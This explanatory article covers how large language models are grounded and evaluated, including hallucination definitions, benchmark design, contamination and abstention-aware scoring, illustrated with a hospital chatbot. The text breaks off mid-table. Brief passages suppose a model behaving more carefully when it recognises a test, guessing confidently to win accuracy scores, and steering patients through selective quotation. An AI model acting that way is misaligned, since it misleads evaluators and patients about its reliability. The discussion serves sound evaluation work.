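# Grounding and evaluating large language models: measuring hallucination, bias, manipulation and copying

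## What has to be measured, and the parts of a system that answers questions

A large language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time by predicting what is likely to come next. Its predictions are based on patterns in the very large body of text on which its developers trained it. People use such models to answer questions, summarise documents and write code. The answers are nearly always fluent, whether right or wrong, so readers can tell little about their accuracy from the style. Evaluation measures how often a model, or a product built around one, fails in a specified way.

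*Grounding and Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Kenthapadi, Sameki and Taly, 2024) surveys this work for companies that deploy models. It covers truthfulness, safety, bias, robustness against attack, privacy and copyright, confidence scores, and transparency, and describes the practical problem, the known methods and the open questions for each. Its longest part is on grounding, which means that every claim in an answer can be attributed to a document in a collection the user has chosen. The survey includes no experiments of its own.

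### A hospital chatbot, from question to answer

The survey gives the example of a healthcare company that wants its chatbot to answer only from articles the company considers authoritative. Suppose a hospital wants the same for patients awaiting surgery. *Privacy Challenges and Solutions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Enhanced LLMs for Healthcare Chatbots* (2025) describes a similar system that teaches neurosurgery patients about their operations. In *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025) built another for the guidelines of NICE, which writes clinical guidance for the UK, and reported figures for each step.

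A patient types, "Can I drink water on the morning of my operation?" The text the model receives is called the prompt. If the prompt held only the question, the model would answer from parametric knowledge, which is what it can state from training alone, and the hospital would have no control over the content. So the hospital uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches relevant passages from the approved articles and puts them in the prompt with the question.

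Fetching needs some preparation. Lewis and colleagues cut 300 guidelines, averaging 9,611 words each, into 10,195 passages, mostly along the guidelines' own headings. An embedding model then turned each passage into a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the system converts it in the same way and looks for the closest matches. It also runs an ordinary keyword search, which helps with rare medical terms. A further model re-sorts the results, and the ten best passages go into the prompt. In testing, those ten included the right passage for 99.1% of 7,901 queries. (A language model had written each query from the very passage the search was supposed to find, so patients' own wording may well be harder.)

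The next step is generation, in which the model receives the passages, the question and a set of instructions. Lewis and colleagues instruct the model to use only the supplied text and to reply "No relevant NICE guidelines were found" when the passages don't help. Such instructions do not guarantee that the model will follow them. Kenthapadi and colleagues warn that a model may depart from its context, especially where the context conflicts with the knowledge stored in its parameters.

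The last part of the system is the guardrail, which checks the draft answer before the patient sees anything. It compares each sentence with the retrieved passages and can block, flag or rewrite whatever the passages do not support.

An error at any of these points can lead to a bad answer. If the search misses the article on fasting, the model may leave out things it would have mentioned without the search. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) examined statements that a good answer had to include but for which the search had missed the evidence. The small model Llama-3.1-8B included 46.7% of them without retrieval and 39.4% with it.

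### True but ungrounded, grounded but false

Kenthapadi and colleagues distinguish grounding, which is attribution to the chosen collection, from factuality, which is attribution to commonly agreed knowledge of the world. Suppose the hospital's fasting article is some years old and tells adults to take no food or drink after midnight. An answer that repeated this advice would be grounded but not factual, because anaesthetists in many countries now let healthy adults drink water until two hours before a planned operation.

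"Drink nothing after midnight" is then grounded, although it is false as a statement of current practice. "You can drink water until two hours before" is true, but the survey counts it as a grounding failure because even a well-supported claim is ungrounded if it disagrees with the collection. The hospital wanted answers it could trace to text its doctors had approved, so this standard fits its purpose even though the ungrounded answer gives the patient better advice. The hospital can correct the outdated advice by replacing the old article.

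An up-to-date article can still mislead. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, points out that clinical guidelines set generic professional standards and do not describe the best treatment for a particular person. For example, a patient whose stomach empties slowly may need a longer fast than the article recommends.

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a test people can use to check grounding, called Attributable to Identified Sources. A statement *s* passes if an ordinary listener would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*," where *P* stands for the passages the system offers as its source.

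The statement must first make sense on its own. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a system answers "he was 25 years old", which nobody can check without knowing that "he" is George Harrison and that the answer gives his age when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released. Annotators therefore judge first whether they can interpret the statement, and then whether the source supports it. They can use some reasoning, so a passage with Harrison's birth date and the album's release date is enough to support his age. They do not judge whether the source is true.

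It also allows omissions. *How Well Do Large Language Models Truly Ground?* (Lee, Joo and colleagues, 2023) calls an answer truly grounded only if it uses all the necessary knowledge in the context and nothing from outside it, and scores the two requirements together. Suppose the fasting article holds four facts that a patient needs, and the chatbot reports two of them and adds nothing. Precision, the share of the answer that the article supports, is 2/2 = 1. Recall, the share of the needed facts that the answer includes, is 2/4 = 0.5. The combined F1 score is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67.

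### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers usually call a plausible statement that is false or unsupported a "hallucination", but they do not agree on what the term covers. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a literature search across fourteen databases that found no consistent usage.

The word "hallucination" entered the field through machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence, and then spread to summarisation. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) counted as hallucination any stretch of a summary that the document does not support. They called it intrinsic if it misrepresents material in the document and extrinsic if it adds material from elsewhere. An addition counts even if it is true. For example, "2016" is an extrinsic hallucination in a summary of an article that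 discusses a London mayoral election but never gives the year. Later work used the same word for false statements about the world, without a source document to check them against.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) objects to that last step. It defines hallucination as inconsistency with what the model had access to, either in its training data or in its input, and treats factuality as a separate problem. For example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 might answer "Tokyo" when asked late in 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place. The answer is wrong, since Paris had hosted them by then, but it is not a hallucination under this definition because it matches the training data. If a model is given a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and is asked where they took place according to the document, "Paris" is factually true but still a hallucination,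 because it contradicts the document.

Suppose the hospital chatbot produces an answer of four sentences, and suppose its training data contained both the old and the new fasting advice.

| Sentence in the answer | Contradicts the article | Lacks support in the article | False about the world | At odds with training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Drink nothing after midnight." | no | no | yes | no |
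| "You can drink water until two hours before." | yes | yes | no | no |
| "Under anaesthetic, food in the stomach can enter the lungs." | no | yes | no | no |
| "A 2019 trial here found that fasting from midnight halves infections." (No such trial exists.) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Hallucination rate, by sentence | 25% | 75% | 50% | 25% |

The hallucination rate for the same text ranges from 25% to 75%. If the evaluator instead counts whole answers, and marks an answer as hallucinated when any sentence in it fails, the rate is 100% in every column.

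Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, labelled 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in machine-written summaries of BBC articles. They counted 32.3% as hallucinated because the article did not support them. Of all items, 15.5% were unsupported but true, 14.8% were unsupported and not shown to be true, and only 1.9% misrepresented the article. About half of the unsupported additions were therefore correct. Maynez and colleagues, working on the same kind of summary, had found that over 90% of such additions, which they called extrinsic hallucinations, were erroneous. They tested different systems and marked any kind of text, whereas Cao and colleagues labelled only named items. Converting an "unsupported" rate into a "false" rate therefore requires checking each addition.

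People also don't readily agree on whether it is a fault for a summary to add true information that the article lacks. The summarisation benchmark *FaithBench* (2024) gave annotators a "benign" label for content that is supported by world knowledge but not in the article, and a "questionable" label for unclear cases. Agreement on both labels was low.

The training-data definition is hard to apply because an outside evaluator can seldom inspect the training data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, on the assumption that most advanced models trained on it. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, broadly share the definition but reply that a model may have learned a claim elsewhere, so a mismatch with Wikipedia proves little. They instead require the model to cite sources, then check that each source exists and that it supports the claim. The second check catches errors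 that the first would miss. In one example, a model cites a real paper on a question set called SimpleQA and says the set contains time-sensitive questions, but according to the paper, the answers must not change over time.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) try to combine the rival definitions in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. They argue that every evaluator has already made three choices, often without stating them: a reference world that determines what is true, a view (the part of that world the model can see), and a policy for conflicts between sources. An answer contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those choices. For the hospital, the reference world is the approved articles, the view is the retrieved passages, and the policy is that articles override the model's memory.

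The scheme is a useful checklist, but it does not settle every case. A claim can also be judged "unknown", in which case it does not count as a hallucination. The sentence about food entering the lungs is therefore not counted as one, unless the evaluator also treats whatever the articles omit as false.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that the answer "I don't know" should not be counted as a hallucination because, unlike a confident error, it warns the reader. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered their questionnaire, 23 thought hallucination should be kept separate from expressed uncertainty, and four had separated the two in their own work.

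Kim and colleagues also split the confident errors by asking the same question in about ten other wordings. If any wording produces the right answer, the model had access to the fact. If none does, and no answer expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation. Adding more wordings can only reduce the number of confabulations, so the count is an upper limit on how many of these facts the model cannot access.

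### Failures that no document can settle

The hospital can check for hallucination by comparing the answer with a reference. Its other possible failures are harder to check because such a comparison is harder to set up.

Unequal treatment often has to be measured by comparing replies. Suppose two patients send the same message under different names, and one gets a fuller explanation of the pain relief on offer. Both replies may be accurate and grounded, and there is often no correct answer that fixes how full the explanation should be. One pair of replies proves little if the model's wording varies from run to run even when the name stays the same. Kenthapadi and colleagues add that a model can look fair on standard tests and still carry subtler biases.

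In the survey, harmful output ranges from racist or violent text to advice on cheating in an exam. It is hard to count because whether a reply is harmful depends on context. A question about the dangerous dose of a painkiller is routine from a ward nurse but alarming from someone who has just written that they want to die. The reply that is right for the nurse could be terrible for the other person, but refusing both would deny the nurse a needed answer.

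Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning. The survey lists manipulative content among the harms of generative AI but has no section on it. Whenever a patient hesitates about surgery, the chatbot could quote the approved articles on the dangers of delay and never those on the risks of the operation. Every sentence would pass a grounding check, but an evaluator who has only the transcript could not observe the effect on what the patient believes and does.

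The chatbot might also reproduce protected text, such as pages of a medical textbook. Kenthapadi and colleagues cite studies in which researchers extracted training data from language models. Matching words are easy to count, but the count alone doesn't establish whether the match infringes copyright, which is a legal question. The source of the text also matters, since a verbatim quotation from an approved article may be what the hospital wants.

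### Three kinds of grader

Somebody or something has to decide whether each answer passes, and evaluators have three options.

Human judgments are the usual reference point, and they are slow to collect. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates check just over 120 claims from ten answers about research papers, which took about ten hours because they had to understand the papers first.

An entailment model is a small model trained to predict whether one text implies another. Here it predicts whether a retrieved passage implies a sentence from the answer, using little enough compute to run as a guardrail on live traffic. According to Kenthapadi and colleagues, such models often make mistakes when the check requires reasoning, as with negation ("none of the articles forbids chewing gum"), quantities such as "many", or words like "latest".

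An LLM judge is a large language model instructed to grade. It handles loose paraphrase better but costs more to run, and its grades need to be checked against people's. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026), a study of an offline assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compared five candidate judges with physicians before choosing one.

Graders also assess different things. Lewis and colleagues used an LLM judge to check whether the claims in each answer followed from the retrieved passages, and their system scored 99.5% with OpenAI's o4-mini as the generator. Seven NHS clinicians then graded the system's answers to the same seventy questions for accuracy and safety. They marked an average of three of the seventy o4-mini answers as unsafe.

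## Choosing the test questions

A hospital can apply the clinicians' grades in Lewis and colleagues' study to its own patients only if the seventy test questions resemble the ones those patients ask. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Even with careful scoring, a benchmark is of little use if its questions are too easy, out of date or about the wrong thing.

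### Building a test set

The first step is to write down the claim that the score should support, in enough detail to show which questions belong in the test. "The chatbot is accurate" is too vague. The hospital might instead write: "When adult patients ask about preparing for surgery, the approved articles support every statement in at least 95% of the chatbot's answers." This specifies whose questions count, what a failure is, and that the percentage is of answers, not sentences. It also shows what the score will not cover, such as questions from parents of young patients.

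The best source of test questions is what patients have actually asked. If the chatbot has not launched yet, the hospital can use messages to its pre-surgery nurses, with names removed. Reusing questions written for another purpose can be misleading. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam. Students sit it without calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A language model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers.

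Rare but risky questions need to be sampled separately. Suppose 2% of questions come from patients who take insulin or blood thinners, for whom a wrong answer could be especially harmful. A random sample of 400 would contain about eight such questions, too few to learn much from. So the hospital sorts its questions into two groups and randomly draws 300 from the ordinary group and 100 from the risky one. The chatbot fails on 12 of the 300 (4%) and 20 of the 100 (20%).

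Pooling these gives 32 failures in 400, or 8%, which overstates the failure rate across all patients because risky questions make up a quarter of the test. The actual rate is 0.98 × 4% + 0.02 × 20%, or about 4.3%. The chatbot would meet the 95% target but still fail on one in five questions from the patients at greatest risk, so the hospital should report both the overall failure rate and the rate for these patients.

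Each question also needs a reference answer for the grader to compare with the chatbot's. Two anaesthetists could each write one independently, noting which passage they relied on, and a third could settle disagreements. When the two disagree, the question may be flawed. For example, "Can I eat before my operation?" has no single answer unless the patient says when the operation is. The set should also include questions that the articles do not answer, to check whether the chatbot declines them.

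Finally, the hospital withholds perhaps 150 of the 400 questions from its developers. They will use the other 250 repeatedly while they adjust the instructions and the search, and will keep whatever raises the score. Some of those changes will help only with these 250 questions. Running the withheld questions just before a release shows how much of the improvement carries over to questions the developers haven't used.

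### Public or private, one turn or several, typical or hard

Publishing a test lets outsiders find its mistakes. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found incorrect answers, repeated questions and a skewed choice of topics in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI had released. They made a cleaned-up version with 1,000 questions, SimpleQA Verified. But developers may later train models on text that includes the published questions and answers. A private test reduces this risk, but readers then have to trust whoever runs the test. Such a test is also not completely private, since testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to the company that runs the model.

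Single questions with short answers are easy to score and give every model the same task. But real patients ask follow-up questions, and a model may build on its own earlier mistake. Fan and colleagues start each of 950 conversations with a fixed question and have a second language model play the user from then on. They found that hallucinations became more frequent in later turns as early errors spread. Models are harder to compare this way, because each follow-up depends on what the tested model has just written, and two models soon face different questions.

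To make a claim about patients in general, the hospital needs typical questions. These are inefficient for studying failures, because a chatbot that fails on 2% of them will produce only about twenty failures in a thousand questions. Adversarial selection instead keeps the questions that some chosen models got wrong. This gives developers more failures to work on and makes it easier to tell strong models apart, but the score is no longer the failure rate that users would see.

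### The FACTS Leaderboard

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe a suite of tests that uses both adversarial selection and a public–private split. Google released it in December 2025. It has four parts, and LLM judges grade all of them:

- **Grounding:** the model receives a document and a request, such as for a summary, and must write a long answer using only that document.
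- **Parametric:** the model answers 2,104 short factual questions without documents or search, which is also called a closed-book test.
- **Search:** the model answers 1,884 questions, many of which take several look-ups, and every model uses the same search engine.
- **Multimodal:** the model answers 1,522 questions about images, such as which locomotive a photograph shows and when it was introduced.

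The people who wrote the grounding requests were told to avoid requests that required expert knowledge or mathematical reasoning. A good grounding score is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot will stay grounded when it has to combine a patient's insulin schedule with fasting rules.

To find hard closed-book questions, Cheng and colleagues started with questions that reflected the interests of many users and picked those on the least popular topics. Language models filtered out questions that lacked a single, short, stable answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro then used web search to draft an answer to each remaining question, and the question stayed only if a Wikipedia page in the results supported the draft. Cheng and colleagues next gave the questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and kept only those that all five got wrong without search. Finally, three people checked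 each question and answer, and corrected or discarded the faulty ones.

This filter has a large effect on the scores. Suppose users ask 1,000 questions and a new model gets 900 right. The filter keeps only the 80 questions that all five open-weight models fail, and the new model answers 24 of those correctly. It scores 30% on the filtered test, although it answers 90% of users' questions correctly. The filtered score can rank models on hard questions, but the hospital cannot use it to estimate how often users will get a wrong answer.

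Filtering can also favour some models over others. Cheng and colleagues filtered the closed-book questions with open-weight models to avoid selecting against any of the commercial models they wanted to rank. In the search part, they removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, which may put that model and its relatives at a disadvantage. The closed-book part may instead favour Gemini models, because Gemini 2.5 Pro both drafted the reference answers and grades the responses. Cheng and colleagues checked the grading by sharing it among Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4, and got the same ranking.

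Google DeepMind (2025) published 3,513 of the examples, roughly half of the suite. Kaggle, a data-science platform that Google owns, holds the private examples and runs the tests. A model that had memorised the public answers should do noticeably better on the public half than on the private half. But the paper's tables average the two halves, so readers can't check for such a gap.

The overall FACTS Score is the average of the four parts. These are some of the results from December 2025, in percent:

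| Model | FACTS Score | Grounding | Closed-book | Search | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 46.9 |
| o3 | 52.0 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 39.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 51.3 | 62.1 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.9 | 58.3 | 16.0 | 67.9 | 41.5 |

GPT-5 mini scored 58.3 with a document to work from and 16.0 from memory alone, but its overall score of 45.9 doesn't show either result. Overall scores could also mislead a hospital into choosing o3 over Claude 4.5 Opus for a lead of less than a point, even though o3 scored 36.2 on grounding and Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1.

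Even a single part can combine different behaviours. GPT-5 mini declined to answer 67.6% of the closed-book questions, so it got only about 16% wrong. The older o4-mini scored higher, at 20.4, but declined just 10.5% of the questions and got about 69% wrong. Which model looks better depends on how the scoring rule treats abstentions.

Newer models have since joined the leaderboard. On 25 March 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the overall leader with 67.71. That is lower than Gemini 3 Pro's December score, so the older model had apparently been removed or rescored. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview also led on search (85.56) and closed-book questions (78.93). GPT-5.2 led on grounding (76.17), and Gemini 2.5 Pro still led on images (46.86), with almost exactly its December score.

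### How test sets fail

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish between them. Fan and colleagues give SimpleQA as an example. GPT-5-thinking with web search scores 95.1% on it, but an estimated 3% of the benchmark's reference answers are wrong, so a model that answered every question correctly would score about 97%.

GPT-5-thinking would have 49 of its 1,000 answers marked wrong. If it answered all 30 faulty questions correctly, 30 of those 49 would be grading mistakes and only 19 would be real errors. If it gave the same wrong answers as the references, the grader would have missed 30 errors, and the real total would be 79. A one-point gap between two models at this level therefore means very little, and a score well above 97% would suggest that a model had learned the faulty references.

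Saturation also depends on the tools a model can use. When Haas and colleagues tested models without search on their cleaned version in September 2025, the best one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a combined score of only 55.6 out of 100.

Label errors can be far more common than 3%. The research group Epoch AI puts the error rate in the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at 43% in the three lower tiers and 40% in the top one. Epoch AI rescales the scores so that the highest attainable score counts as 100%, which turns a raw 40% on the lower tiers into 0.40 / 0.57, or about 70%. This makes the scores easier to compare with those from other tests, but the faulty problems still can't be used to determine which model is better at mathematics.

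Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions or close variants of them. The model may then recall answers it could not have worked out. Bean and colleagues consider this likely even when developers act in good faith. They cite GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When researchers wrote new problems of the same kind, models did significantly worse on them, probably because of contamination. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions private and adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that developers can search for to keep the test out of their training data.

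A test can become contaminated even if its questions never leak. Once it becomes popular, developers keep the methods that raise scores on it, as the hospital's developers do with their 250 open questions.

Some reference answers go out of date. The FACTS questions are supposed to have answers that never change or that refer to a stated date, and for the search part, human raters also judged whether each answer was likely to change within five years. But one published closed-book example asks for the boxer Cristian Mijares's record without giving a date, so its reference answer would become wrong if he fought again. A test limited to stable facts also can't measure how a model handles fast-changing information, a gap that Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. The hospital can't avoid changing facts, so it should link each reference answer to a particular version of an article and check the answer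 again whenever the article changes.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Exam-like wording, a tidy format or an implausible scenario could reveal that no real patient is asking, and a model that is more careful during tests will look safer than it is. One check is to ask the same question in two forms, once as a neat exam item and once inside a realistic conversation with typing errors and irrelevant details. Suppose the chatbot invents facts in 4% of its answers to the neat versions and 9% of its answers to the realistic ones. The 4% is then too optimistic for the ward, and the hospital should rely on the 9% whatever the cause of the difference. The comparison can't establish that recognition is the cause, since messy wording may simply be harder to answer.

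### Whether a test measures what its name promises

All of these failures weaken construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the thing it is named after. Bean and colleagues reviewed how well benchmark developers attend to it. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. A team of 29 experts read those, kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and filled in a questionnaire on each.

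Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested ideas such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The choice of questions was also weak, with 12.3% of papers relying entirely on data that was easy to get and another 27.0% relying on it in part. Only 16.0% reported uncertainty or used statistical tests to compare models. About half (53.4%) offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to.

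These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently read a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review's coverage ends in 2024 and leaves out tests that companies release without peer review.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, studied the same problem by running 56 benchmarks on 53 models. They reasoned that two benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models in a similar order. Benchmarks of the same ability, such as reasoning or knowledge, mostly agreed in their rankings, although reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with one another. Safety benchmarks that shared a label, such as "refusal" or "bias", often agreed only weakly, and some pairs ranked the models in roughly opposite orders.

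The format of the answers sometimes mattered more than the subject. For example, a multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with free-text answers. Across tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement does not prove a test is badly made, because a word like "bias" may cover several separate things. Still, the result gives the hospital a good reason not to turn patients' open questions into multiple choice to make scoring easier.

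### Keeping a test set up to date

Test sets need maintenance because models improve and people find mistakes in the questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes evaluations as falling behind the progress they are supposed to measure. On 27 October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, announced a revision of AA-Omniscience, its test of knowledge and hallucination. The company removed questions that had become too easy or that it had already made public, added new ones, and rewrote those that were ambiguous or faulty. The revised test has 3,000 private questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

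Artificial Analysis also released a new public subset, adjusted so that models get similar accuracy and hallucination rates on the public and private questions. Outsiders can inspect representative examples without seeing the private questions. Models' overall scores on the revised test are 2 points lower on average than before, but the median drop is only 0.6, so a few models must have fallen by much more.

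Removing easy questions lowers scores even when the models have not changed. In the same update, Artificial Analysis dropped 30 of the 70 research-level physics questions in CritPt v2, those that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. A model that solved those 30 and 24 of the other 40 would score 77% (54/70) on the full set but 60% (24/40) on the remaining questions. The hospital will have the same problem whenever it replaces old questions, and the simplest remedy is to run the previous version of the chatbot on the new test as well.

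## Scoring short answers when the model may decline

Most short-answer tests report accuracy, the number of right answers divided by the number of questions. "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that declines, because a few of its guesses will be right.

In the closed-book part of FACTS, o4-mini outscored GPT-5-mini despite giving far more wrong answers. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when they ran both models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined to answer the rest, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong.

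They then ran both models again with an instruction never to decline. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, so its earlier low score came from declining, not from knowing less. But its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. The instruction added about 6 right answers and 56 wrong ones per hundred questions, so GPT-5-mini had been right to decline nearly all the questions it declined.

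### Why pretraining leads to invented facts

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the same work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

They trace such errors to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a very large collection of text. They prove that a model trained this way will produce some errors even if the text contains none. The proof turns the model into a classifier that sorts statements into valid and invalid. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. Half of the classifier's test consists of valid statements from the training text, and the other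 half of false statements picked at random. The result is a lower limit on the model's errors:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the cut-off and their share of the training text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if the two differed, rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

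If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, one date is valid, 364 are false, and the model has no basis for choosing between them. It gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. The only date it misclassifies is the true one, but that date makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 50%. With δ at zero, the limit is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that picks a date at random is wrong at about the same rate, 364 times in 365.

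A model can learn spelling and grammar from patterns across many examples, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the number of facts that appear only once in the training text to estimate how many the model never saw. Suppose the text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are the only one for that person. Then about 20% of any further mentions would concern people whose birthdays the text hasn't covered. A pretrained model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. Capitals of countries appear repeatedly, so the minimum error rate for them is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

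The theorem applies to models that still match the statistics of their training text, so it does not show that a finished product must hallucinate. Later training can teach a model to decline more often than that text alone would lead it to. Errors also have other causes. Models have often invented references to books and papers, even though real references usually appear in several places online. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a less reliable store of titles than a database.

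### Why right-or-wrong grading sustains guessing

Developers try to remove these errors after pretraining, and several methods work. Both papers argue that the usual tests make such methods look bad. If a model has a 10% chance of being right, a guess scores 0.1 points on average and declining scores zero. Guessing has the higher average score whenever the chance of being right is above zero, so a developer who picks the version with the highest accuracy will tend to pick one that guesses.

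Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores replies to real users on a ten-point scale. An "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 because it doesn't solve the user's problem, while a fair reply with factual errors could get 5 or 6.

This is good evidence about which behaviour scores well on the tests, but weaker evidence that the tests are why models still guess. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though declining to answer lowered its accuracy, so developers do not make decisions by these scores alone.

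### Putting a price on a wrong answer

Kalai and colleagues propose a remedy that starts with an old idea from exams. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0, and declining earns *t*, a number between 0 and 1. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average, so it should answer only when *p* is greater than *t*, which is therefore called the threshold.

Subtracting *t* from every score and dividing the result by 1 − *t* turns the same rule into a penalty. A right answer still earns 1, declining now earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). At *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points.

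Suppose model A answers all of 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 45 right and 5 wrong, and declines 50. At *t* = 0.75, A earns 60 points and B earns 45 + 0.75 × 50 = 82.5. A model that declined everything would earn 75, so A does worse than that. In penalty form, A scores 60 − 3 × 40 = −60 and B scores 45 − 3 × 5 = 30, with zero for declining everything. Other thresholds give other results:

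| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 60 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −60 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −300 | 0 |

The two models tie at *t* = 0.3, where B's 45 + 0.3 × 50 equals A's 60. If they agree on the 50 questions that both answer, A got 15 of the other 50 right, or 30%. Guessing on those 50 was worthwhile only if a 30% chance of being right was good enough.

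Examiners have long penalized wrong answers, but the prompt in a language model test usually doesn't mention any penalty. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the prompt to state the scoring rule, an approach they call an open rubric. The prompt would instruct the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below, say, 75%, and state that abstaining earns 75% of the credit. Existing benchmarks could add these instructions without changing their questions, so developers would not need a separate hallucination test that few people look at.

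The right threshold depends on the use. An invented expansion of an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. If a hospital chose *t* = 0.9 for its pre-surgery chatbot, one wrong answer would cancel out nine right ones. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold in their questions, so a test that states one is less like ordinary use. This matters less for the hospital, which writes the chatbot's instructions and can state the threshold in them.

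### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis's test of knowledge and hallucination deducts one point for each wrong answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which has 6,000 hard questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer without documents or tools. They are prompted to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong.

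An LLM judge sorts the replies into four groups: right (*c*), partly right (*p*), wrong (*i*) and declined (*a*). For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, and "25" counts as partly right. Two of the measures are:

Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

Hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The index, which Artificial Analysis now calls the net score, runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is the percentage of questions a model answers wrongly, out of those it fails to answer correctly.

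GPT-5 (high) and Grok 4 both got 39 of every hundred questions right. GPT-5's hallucination rate on the other 61 was 81%, so it gave about 0.81 × 61 = 49 wrong answers, and its index is about 39 − 49 = −10. Grok 4's rate was 64%, so it gave about 39 wrong answers and its index is about zero. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8, although it got only 36% right, because it gave only about 31 wrong answers per hundred questions.

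A model can have a low hallucination rate and still give more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lower rates, 26%, but it got only 16% of the questions right. It gave wrong answers to 26% of the remaining 84%, or about 22% of all the questions.

These are some results on the revised questions, version 1.1. The accuracies, rates and net scores come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), except for figures marked ≈, which are calculated from the others using the formulas.

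| Model and effort setting | Right, % | Hallucination rate, % | Wrong per 100 questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | ≈57 | ≈12 | 67 |
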